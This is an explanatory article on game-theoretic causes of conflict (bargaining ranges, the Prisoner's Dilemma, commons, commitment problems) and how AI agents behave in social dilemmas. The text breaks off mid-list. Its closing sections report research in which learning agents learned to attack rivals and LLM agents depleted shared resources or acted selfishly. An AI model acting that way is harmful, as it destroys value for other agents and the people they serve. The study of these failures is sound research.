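# Social Dilemmas and Private Information as Causes of Conflict Between Autonomous Agents

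## Conflict between agents as avoidable loss

Social dilemmas and private information are two explanations that economists and political scientists give for conflict among competent agents. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting in a way that leaves the whole group worse off, as when the boats on a lake together take more fish than the lake can replace. Private information is relevant information that one agent has and another lacks, and it can stop them from reaching a deal that would benefit both. Scholars developed these ideas to understand people, firms and states, and AI safety researchers now apply them to AI systems that trade, negotiate or manage shared resources on someone's behalf.

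In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to serve its own goals or those of whoever it acts for. A shopper, a government, and a program that buys electricity for a factory are all agents.

### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts it with decision theory, in which the only opponent is nature. Wondering whether it will rain gives a farmer a problem in decision theory, which becomes a problem in game theory when the farmer also has to work out how much wheat the neighbours will plant while they reason about the same thing. The definition of the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes the possibility that none of the players intended the outcome.

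A game consists of agents, called players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs each receives from every combination of strategies. A payoff, such as a firm's profit for the year, is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. A strategy is a plan of action, such as "match any price cut my rival makes". An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. For example, when everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left.

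Equilibria need not be good for anyone. When one of two rival firms raises its output, the market price falls. The other firm then raises its output to defend its market share, and the price falls again. In *Award ceremony speech*, given for the 1994 economics prize, Mäler warned that strategic interaction can "quite often cause collective irrationality" even though each party acts rationally, and gave trade wars and pollution as examples.

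In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing during the nuclear arms race, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that hardly any real decisions are like this. Most are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly coincide and partly clash. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) repeats one of Schelling's illustrations, in which two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Both drivers want to avoid a collision, but each wants to go first.

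Economists measure waste against the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no agent can gain without another losing. If two heirs each hold the heirloom that the other wants, they are off the frontier, and a swap puts them on it. Outcomes on the frontier can still be unfair, such as one in which one heir has everything and the other nothing.

Agents also differ in what they know. A regulator may think it 60 per cent likely that a firm's costs are low and 40 per cent likely that they are high, while the firm's managers know which is true. An information asymmetry exists when one side knows more than the other. Game theorists call the private facts about an agent its type, so the regulator here assigns probabilities to two possible types of firm. John Harsanyi showed in the late 1960s how to find equilibria in games like this, a problem most theorists had thought unsolvable.

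### What counts as conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses "conflict" more broadly than everyday speech does, to cover every case in which the agents in a mixed-motive game end up off the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits count because a settlement would have saved the lives and money they consume. Depleting a common natural resource also counts, as does a race to the bottom on legislation, in which governments might loosen their rules one after another to attract the same businesses. The term excludes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of others.

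This broad definition is useful because it provides one test for very different cases. A conflict occurred if another feasible outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off, regardless of who started it or whether anyone meant harm. The test also applies to equilibria. It compares what happened with every outcome the agents could have jointly brought about, whether or not each had reason to play its part, so a trade war can be both an equilibrium and a conflict.

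A drawback of defining conflict as avoidable loss is that the word then covers situations with little in common on the surface. Crews that overfish a lake are in conflict under this definition, but they do not fight or threaten each other and may never meet, so advice about deterrence or peace talks is of little use to them. The definition also leaves out some events that most people would call conflicts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a game in which two countries decide whether to mobilise their armies over a patch of territory. If only one mobilises, it takes the whole patch without a war. The loser has a grievance, but nothing could improve its position without making the winner worse off, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier and does not count as conflict.

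Extortion is an awkward case for the same reason. Hammond and colleagues list it as an instance of conflict, but a threat that uses no resources and succeeds immediately only transfers value from the victim to the extorter. Under their definition, extortion becomes conflict when something is wasted, for example when the victim refuses and the extorter carries out the threat. The definition covers loss that the agents could have avoided, so injustice has to be assessed separately.

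### The puzzle of costly fighting

If fighting is wasteful and the agents know this beforehand, it is puzzling that they fight at all. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central question about war. The two sides could in principle agree in advance on whatever a war would settle, and avoid the losses from fighting.

In a simple model, agents A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's payoff by b, both greater than zero. These amounts are relative to the value of the prize, so they are large when fighting is very destructive or when neither side cares much about the prize.

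On average, then, A gets p − a from a fight, and B gets 1 − p − b. Suppose they instead agree to give A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers this to fighting if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both than fighting.

That interval is the bargaining range. Its ends come from the two agents' reservation values, the worst terms that each would accept rather than fight. Its width is a + b, which is precisely what the fight would destroy. Since both costs are above zero, the range is never empty. (When p is close to 0 or 1, part of the interval falls outside the prize, but some of it always remains inside.)

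If p = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a fight is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to B, so the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Outcome | A receives | B receives | Total | Do both prefer it to fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight (average result) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | – |
| A's share is 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 | No, A would rather fight |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
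| A's share is 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | Yes |
| A's share is 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | No, B would rather fight |

The middle of the range is 0.55, slightly in A's favour, because B would lose more from a fight. Even if A fights and wins, it ends with 0.9 and B with −0.2, whereas A would have 1 and B would have 0 if B had handed over the entire prize at the outset. Fearon calls war inefficient *ex post* because, once it is over, both sides would have preferred the same result without fighting.

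Wanting the same thing therefore does not by itself explain why agents fight. In the model, both agents want the whole prize, but a bargaining range still exists, so their dispute could end in a deal. Expecting to gain from fighting does not explain it either. In the example, the agents expect to gain 0.4 and 0.3 from fighting compared with getting nothing, but a rational agent would compare fighting with the best deal it could have had. Fearon made this argument against a well-known theory that war is rational when both sides expect its benefits to exceed its costs. The absence of a world government is not a sufficient explanation either, because it explains why nothing stops states from using force but not why they would choose such a wasteful method. Economists who study litigation face the same puzzle, because a plaintiff and a defendant could settle for roughly what the court would award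 and save the lawyers' fees.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, the agents must accept that there is one true probability of A's winning, even if they estimate it differently. Second, they must have no taste for gambling. An agent who would rather toss a coin for everything than take half for certain may reject every division. Fearon likens such a leader to a compulsive gambler and names Hitler as a possible example. Risk aversion, by contrast, widens the bargaining range. Third, the prize must be divisible. Two princes cannot each have half of a throne, though the one who gives way can be compensated with money or in another dispute. Lotteries are another solution, and Mafia families have apparently used them to allocate construction contracts. But Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities),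 that once the draw is over, the loser has no reason to concede unless some commitment holds it to the result.

### Two ways to miss a deal

An explanation of conflict therefore has to show what keeps the agents from an outcome they would all prefer. In a social dilemma, they know of the better outcome but cannot sustain it. The crews on the lake may know that smaller catches would mean more fish for everyone in five years, but if they agreed on a limit, each would gain by exceeding it while the others complied. Fearon identifies the same obstacle in some wars and calls it a commitment problem, the inability to make a promise that one will later have reason to keep. The two sides may understand each other's motives completely and still distrust each other, because "a structure of preferences and opportunities" gives one of them an incentive to break the agreement.

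Private information can prevent agents from identifying an outcome that is better for all of them, even when they would all keep to it once they reached it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a second-hand car sale. Suppose the owner of a sound car would sell for as little as $6,000 and a buyer would pay up to $8,000 for a sound car. Any price in between benefits both, and neither would later want to undo the sale. However, the buyer cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, and the owner of a bad car would offer the same assurances. The buyer may therefore turn down a sound car at a price that would have benefited both.

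The worked example shows how the same thing happens in a dispute. Suppose only B knows its own cost of fighting, and A thinks it could be 0.2 or 0.02. The bargaining range starts at 0.4 in both cases, but it ends at 0.7 if B's cost is high and at 0.52 if it is low. If A knew the cost was 0.2, it could demand slightly less than 0.7 and B would accept. Because A doesn't know, demanding 0.65 would get it a very good deal if B's cost is high but lead to a fight if it is low, and A may rationally take that risk.

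Estimates of strength can differ as well. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will now insist on at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6, so no division is acceptable to both, even though some division would leave both better off than fighting, whatever the true probability is. Fearon, following Harsanyi, argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement means that at least one agent has information the other lacks. Both sides would benefit from pooling what they know. They fail to do so largely because an agent can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, and the other side knows this.

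One can tell the two causes apart by asking what would remove them. An inspector with the power to punish would end the overfishing, while full knowledge of one another's finances would leave the crews as tempted as before. A and B's conflict would be resolved by reliable information about B's costs, since an authority ready to enforce any treaty would not tell A how much B would concede. Research on computer programs that are transparent to one another supports this distinction. Di Giovanni and Clifton write in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that this research had shown how conditional commitments can overcome failures of cooperation when agents have complete information, but had neglected the losses that come from private information.

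### Why the causes are structural

Both causes are structural. They lie in the agents' incentives and in how information is spread among them, so conflict can arise without malice or incompetence. Cleverer fishermen with the same bills to pay would still be tempted to overfish, and a more skilful negotiator would still not know what the other side is hiding. Irrationality, spite (valuing another's loss) and prizes that cannot be divided also cause conflict, and can operate alongside these two causes.

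This matters for AI because conflict between agents may remain as systems improve, whereas many of today's failures look like failures of competence that better systems would avoid. Hammond and colleagues expect better systems to avoid miscoordination, since agents with the same goal need only communicate well. They do not expect the same for bargaining failures, which arise from strategic incentives and may therefore persist despite general advances in AI. Agents that each serve their own user faithfully can also come into conflict if the users' interests diverge.

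*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives two reasons why AI systems might not be able to observe one another in full: monitoring is costly, and an agent may hold information in internal representations that nobody can read. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a dispute between people and artificial general intelligence, and argues that information failures are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Both arguments are theoretical, and Clifton gives a reason for some optimism: advanced systems might let their counterparts inspect copies of them, and so prove things about themselves that no human negotiator could.

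A more basic objection is that structural causes are present nearly all the time. States have always had secrets and have never had a world police force, yet most pairs of states are at peace in most years. Fearon conceded this point. The presence of either cause can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. Explaining that requires models in which quantities vary, such as the cost of fighting, the speed at which one side is gaining power, or the reward for breaking an agreement that others keep.

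## Why agents in a social dilemma miss an outcome they all prefer

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, each of two agents can either cooperate, which serves the group, or defect, which serves the agent itself at the group's expense. For example, two factories on the same river can each treat their waste (cooperate) or dump it (defect).

| | B treats its waste | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
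| A treats its waste | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A dumps | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B treats its waste, A gets 5 by dumping and 3 by treating. If B dumps, A gets 1 by dumping and 0 by treating. Dumping is therefore A's dominant strategy, because it gives A more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both dump and get 1, although both would have got 3 by treating.

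Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a review of laboratory experiments, defines the game by the order of four payoffs. T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that the agents can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The factories' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet both conditions.

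Mutual dumping is the only equilibrium among the four outcomes in the table, and the only outcome off the Pareto frontier. Like the crews on the lake, the agents would gain nothing from knowing more about each other.

The payoffs should include everything an agent cares about. Suppose A's managers would feel so bad about polluting B's water while B treated its waste that dumping was worth only 2.5 to them instead of 5. A would then treat its waste as long as B did, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This complicates the experiments described below, since researchers can control how much money people earn but not how they feel about it.

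### Stag hunt and chicken

Two other games resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, and rearranging the same four numbers produces them.

| Game | Defect against a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One defects and the other cooperates |

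In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch hares alone. Hunting the stag is the best reply to a partner who does the same, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The hunters can still fail to cooperate if they doubt each other. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability q expects 5q from hunting the stag and 3q + (1 − q) from hunting hares. Hunting the stag is better only if q is more than one third.

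Talking should help here, because two hunters who agree on the stag have no reason to break the agreement. Fearon considers it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the good outcome if this were their only problem. But talking may still fail, because with these payoffs even a hunter who intends to chase hares gains if the other goes after the stag (3 rather than 1), and so has a reason to promise to join in.

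Chicken describes the two trucks loaded with dynamite, whose drivers would each rather give way than crash. The outcome is on the Pareto frontier if one gives way, but both lose if both insist. Besides the two equilibria in the table, there is a third in which each driver insists with probability 2/3. They then crash 4 times in 9 and get an average payoff of 1.67 each, whereas they would get 3 each if both gave way.

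A rule that gives priority to uphill traffic would solve the drivers' problem without any police, since neither driver gains by breaking it when the other keeps it. A rule alone can't solve the factories' problem, because each factory gains 2 by dumping while the other complies.

### Public goods and commons

Economists model larger groups with a public goods game. Each of n agents decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by k and divides it equally among all n agents, including those who gave nothing. Each unit contributed therefore returns k/n to the giver. If k is more than 1 but less than n, the group gains from every contribution but the contributor loses.

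With k = 2 and four agents, a contributor gets back 0.5 for every unit given. Suppose each agent starts with 20 units. If all contribute everything, each ends with 40, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 and the other three with 30 each.

In a group of 64, full cooperation still doubles everyone's money, but a contributor gets back only 0.03 per unit. A lone free rider ends with about 59, while each of the others loses only about 0.6 out of 40. Free riding is therefore more profitable than in a smaller group, and harder for any one victim to notice. This comparison assumes that the same benefit is divided among more people. Some benefits aren't divided this way. A lighthouse is just as bright for each ship when more ships pass, so in such cases k grows with n and a larger group need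 not have a worse problem.

A commons is a resource that many can use and that one user's consumption depletes. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) uses the example of a pasture open to all. Each herdsman keeps as many cattle as possible, because the owner of an extra animal gets all the proceeds from it but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. This may do no harm for centuries while war, poaching and disease limit the numbers of people and animals. Once life becomes stable, the herds outgrow the land.

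Suppose five crews share the lake from the previous section. It holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. If each crew takes 10 tonnes each season, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12 whenever it can, the lake is empty after three seasons.

| Season | Stock if crews take 10 | Catch per crew | Stock if crews try to take 12 | Catch per crew |
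|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 12 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 12 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Catching one extra tonne today means two tonnes less to catch next season. A crew that owned the lake would bear that whole loss, so it would leave the fish in the water. When five crews share the lake, a crew that takes the extra tonne bears only a fifth of the loss, 0.4 tonnes, so it takes the fish. This is the public goods game again, with k = 2 and n = 5, where leaving a tonne in the water is a contribution to the common pot. The crews also get little warning from their own catches, because after three seasons of overfishing each has caught 32 tonnes, still more than the 30 it would have caught with restraint.

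### How repetition can sustain cooperation

The factories will face the same choice next year, when B can respond to what A does now. Whether this deters A depends on how much A cares about later payoffs. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. This weight can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next round.

Suppose each agent uses permanent retaliation: it cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. If A keeps cooperating, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

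δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a weight of 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. With a weight of 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so A defects even though B will never cooperate again.

The sucker's payoff doesn't appear in this condition because the calculation assumes that A is sure of B's strategy. If A thinks B is just as likely to always defect, A also has to consider the 0 it would get by cooperating in the first round. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if δ is at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = 3/5. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when δ meets this stricter condition.

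In theory, a known last round destroys cooperation, however many rounds there are. If everyone knows that the game ends after round ten, neither agent has a future to protect in that round, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit, and they defect then too. The same reasoning leads back to round one. This result assumes that all the agents care only about their own payoffs, reason this way, and know that the others do.

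Anonymity has a similar effect. If 101 traders pair off at random each day and keep no records, someone who was cheated has only a 1 per cent chance of meeting the cheat the next day. In a public goods game with 64 members, a member who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts 62 others who did nothing wrong, and may look like a free rider too. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of large populations and emphasises that how much agents cooperate depends on who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

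Retaliation also requires the victim to survive. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer mutual peace to a gunfight. However much they value the future, they can't secure peace, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

Even under the right conditions, repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Always defecting remains an equilibrium at any value of δ, since an agent gains nothing by cooperating alone. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each more than it could guarantee itself alone. Some of these equilibria are very unequal. If both factories have a weight of 0.9, for example, A could treat its waste every year while B dumps every second year, with permanent dumping as the penalty for any departure. A would average 1.5 and B would average 4. A accepts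 this because permanent dumping would give it only 1 a year. The theory does not predict which equilibrium will arise, and the agents may get stuck in one that is bad for both.

### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Experimenters can't run an endless game, so they end games at random. After every round, the pair plays on with a fixed probability, δ, that both players know. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 subjects made 157,170 choices for money. Each subject played a series of games. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round.

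| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is also risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

The condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) predicts well when cooperation will fail, but poorly when people will cooperate. Many beginners cooperate when cooperation isn't an equilibrium, but most stop as they gain experience. When cooperation was an equilibrium, almost half of the experienced subjects still defected, and cooperation rates were high only when δ was far above even the stricter threshold.

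Experience also explains why early studies found little effect of repetition. For one set of payoffs, the review estimates that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increases cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a subject's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth. The reviewers ran the experiments that supplied 73 per cent of the subjects, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

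People do not reason backwards from a known last round as thoroughly as the theory assumes. In games with a fixed ending, many cooperate at first and stop near the end, instead of defecting from the start. In Dal Bó (2005), *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, subjects did cooperate more when games ended at random than when games of the same expected length had a fixed ending. A later public goods experiment found no overall difference between the two kinds of ending, only a sharper drop in cooperation in the final round when subjects knew it was coming.

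The choices also show retaliation. Most subjects' behaviour fits one of three strategies: always defecting, permanent retaliation, and tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. A subject whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. People with the same incentives can therefore behave differently because of whom they met early on, much as one would expect in a game with several equilibria.

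### Agreements and punishment

The factories could also meet and promise to treat their waste. In theory this achieves nothing in a one-off game, because dumping still gives each factory a higher payoff whether or not the other keeps its promise. Such promises are cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. A penalty of more than 2 for dumping would change the outcome if somebody were willing and able to impose it, because a factory that dumped while the other complied would then get less than 3.

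If group members punish free riders themselves, the punisher makes the effort while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows, so punishment is a public good too. Selfish agents would leave it to others, and free riders who knew this would not expect to be punished. Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction with 112 students in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999). In groups of four, each student received 20 tokens per period and could contribute to a project that returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token given. Each would have earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

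The students played ten periods without punishment and ten with it, half of the sessions and more beginning with punishment. When punishment was available, they saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to assign points to one another. Every point cut the recipient's earnings for the period by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, and others joined a new random group every period. The students knew which period was the last, so selfish players should never have punished or contributed at all. In the final period, the average contributions out of 20 tokens were:

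| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over time, and most students gave nothing in the last period. With punishment, 82.5 per cent of students in stable groups gave all 20 tokens in the last period. Students most heavily punished those who gave much less than the rest. In stable groups, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, and so lost about two thirds of that period's earnings. Most of those punished for giving fewer than 20 tokens gave more in the next period.

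Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. In a separate questionnaire, they asked students to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 when the others gave between 14 and 18. The median anger rating was 6 on a scale of 7. Agents who felt no anger and cared only about their own earnings would have had no reason to punish strangers.

The option to punish also lowered earnings at first, by about 40 per cent in the opening period. Stable groups earned more with it than without it from the fourth period on, and changing groups did so from the ninth. By the end, the gains were about 20 per cent in stable groups and 10 per cent in changing ones. In stable groups, the threat of punishment had by then become credible enough that members seldom had to carry it out. Where people meet only a few times, punishment could raise contributions and still leave the group poorer.

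### Hardin and Ostrom on the commons

Hardin's argument assumes that users do not restrain one another. Hardin began the essay with the nuclear arms race, in which both sides gained military power and lost security, as an example of a problem that science and technology alone could not solve. Hardin proposed ending free access, either through private ownership or through coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to.

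The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people manage forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. *Beyond Markets and States*, her lecture for the 2009 economics prize, describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous participants overuse a shared resource, as the theory predicts. When they can talk, they take less and earn more, even though nothing enforces what they say. It also draws on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always organise and protect such resources better than their users do.

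*Popular information*, the Nobel organisation's introduction to the 2009 prize, describes how modern dams in Nepal damaged cooperation between farmers. Upstream farmers could take more than their share of the water, but they needed downstream farmers' labour to keep repairing the old dams of stone, mud and trees. When the government and foreign donors built durable dams of concrete and steel, upstream farmers no longer needed this help, so the risk of losing it no longer deterred them from taking the water. Crop yields were often higher around the primitive dams. The old arrangement worked like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which downstream farmers could retaliate by withholding their labour, and the new dams made that threat ineffective.

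Grasslands in Asia are a closer comparison to Hardin's pasture. In Mongolia, herders kept their tradition of moving their animals with the seasons. The governments of neighboring Russia and China settled herders in state collectives, and China later divided much of its grassland into private plots. Satellite images showed more damage in the Russian and Chinese areas than in Mongolia. So state control and private property both did worse than shared use by groups with their own customs.

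These findings refute the claim that shared resources must end in ruin unless a state or private owners take over, but not Hardin's reasoning about a pasture that is open to all. The successful groups that Ostrom studied had rules about who could use the resource and how much they could take. Members watched one another, and penalties usually started mild and grew with repeated offences. These rules and penalties in effect changed the game, and they were often a local version of the agreed coercion that Hardin recommended.

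This success may not extend to other communities and resources. Communities that survived long enough for researchers to visit may have had unusually favourable conditions, and those whose resources collapsed long ago are harder to study. Neighbours who share a canal can identify whoever takes too much water, and will still live beside that person next year. Users of the open ocean or the atmosphere are far more numerous, and many never meet.

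### When a stronger agent would break its promise

Some promises fail because the agent who makes them will later be strong enough to break them. Suppose A is strong today but weakening relative to B, and a prize worth 1 is at stake today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If A fights now, the winner takes both prizes. A has a 0.7 chance of winning and loses 0.2 by fighting, win or lose, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A.

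If A waits, its chance of winning tomorrow falls to 0.1. B's cost of fighting will then be 0.05, so B could expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from a fight and won't accept less. That leaves at most 0.15 of tomorrow's prize for A. Even if B hands over all of today's prize, A gets at most 1.15 in total, so A attacks.

Both could do better if A took 0.8 today and 0.5 tomorrow, for a total of 1.3, leaving B with 0.7. B would get less than 0.6 from a war today, since it has only a 0.3 chance of winning both prizes and would lose something by fighting. But tomorrow B can get at least 0.85 by breaking the bargain, instead of the 0.5 it would get by keeping it. A knows this today, so it can't rely on B's promise to keep the bargain, even if B is sincere.

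This is a simplified version of Fearon's account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whereas the usual explanation is that it fears being attacked later. Neither side has private information. B would even gain from giving up some of its future strength, if it could do so reliably, because A would then have no need to attack.

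Fearon's full model has no final period. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ its higher chance from the next period on, and c the declining side's cost of fighting, measured against a prize of 1 in each period. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Large shifts in power and low costs of fighting thus make war more likely. So does patience, although it has the opposite effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cares more about the future has more to lose from being weak later. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and c is 0.5. If δ is 0.6, the left side is −0.08 and the right side is 0.08, so there is peace. If δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.005, so the declining side attacks.

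The disputed object can itself be a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed Stalin would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war both had wanted to avoid. Fearon also sees preventive motives in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down.

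An advantage for whoever attacks first can also make promises of peace not credible. Suppose that in the earlier dispute over a prize of 1, where fighting costs A 0.1 and B 0.2, whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. To refrain from attacking, A needs at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize, and B needs at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. These shares add up to 1.1, so no division can keep both sides from wanting to attack. Fearon doubts that real first-strike advantages are often this large. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer. A smaller advantage would still narrow the bargaining range and make other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

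In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over sources of power to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Powell also treats disputes over indivisible prizes as commitment problems, because a lottery could settle them if the loser were bound to accept the result.

Historical cases rarely allow researchers to separate these causes, because states with commitment problems usually have private information too. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, therefore varied the two causes separately in the laboratory. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. This suggests that a shift in power can cause fighting without private information, as Fearon's model implies, but not that private information is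 harmless when power is stable. Quek also found that Japan's decisions before it went to war with the United States in 1941 fitted the experimental results on commitment.

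## How AI agents behave in social dilemmas

Students in laboratory experiments often cooperate where purely selfish agents would not. AI agents may not behave like either, so researchers have put them in social dilemmas and measured how much of the available benefit the group obtains.

A group can do badly because of a failure of incentive or a failure of coordination. In a failure of incentive, even if the group reached the better outcome, an agent would gain by leaving it, as each factory would gain by dumping. In a failure of coordination, the agents do not reach the better outcome, although none of them would gain by leaving it, as when two stag hunters both chase hares.

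### Learning agents and GovSim

An agent defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a single move, but overfishing a lake takes many small decisions over a season. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) therefore defines a sequential social dilemma as a game of many moves in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe strategies instead of single moves. The long-run payoffs of these strategies must have the same structure as the payoffs in a one-move dilemma.

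In one game, two agents collected apples that grew back after a delay. Either agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no direct reward, and the agents weren't programmed to attack. They learned to do so by trial and error over 40 million steps, because an agent that removed its rival had the apples to itself. They fired far more where apples were scarce or where a hit kept the rival away for longer.

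Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, bring habits from their training to any game they play. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested LLMs with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share the lake from the previous section. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. A run succeeds if the fish stock lasts 12 months. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

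In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, the best of 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained the shared resource in 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. The weakest models emptied the lake in the first month, leaving each agent with an average of 20 tonnes of fish, when restraint would have brought 120. The researchers attributed these failures to poor foresight. Agents sustained the resource for longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

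These models are now old, and better ones should have more foresight. But another test in the same study points to a problem that foresight would not solve. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

### What happens when users copy success

An AI assistant's behaviour depends partly on which model its user picks and what the user asks for. If selfish assistants earn more, users may switch to them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this switching with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

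They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into computer code. In half of the requests they asked for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half for a "Selfish" one. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. The code runs without further calls to the model, so hundreds of agents can play together with little computation. A developer can also read a strategy before using it.

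Agents following the strategies played three games of 20 rounds. In each round, an agent either cooperated or defected, knowing only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, the organiser doubles the contributions and divides them equally.
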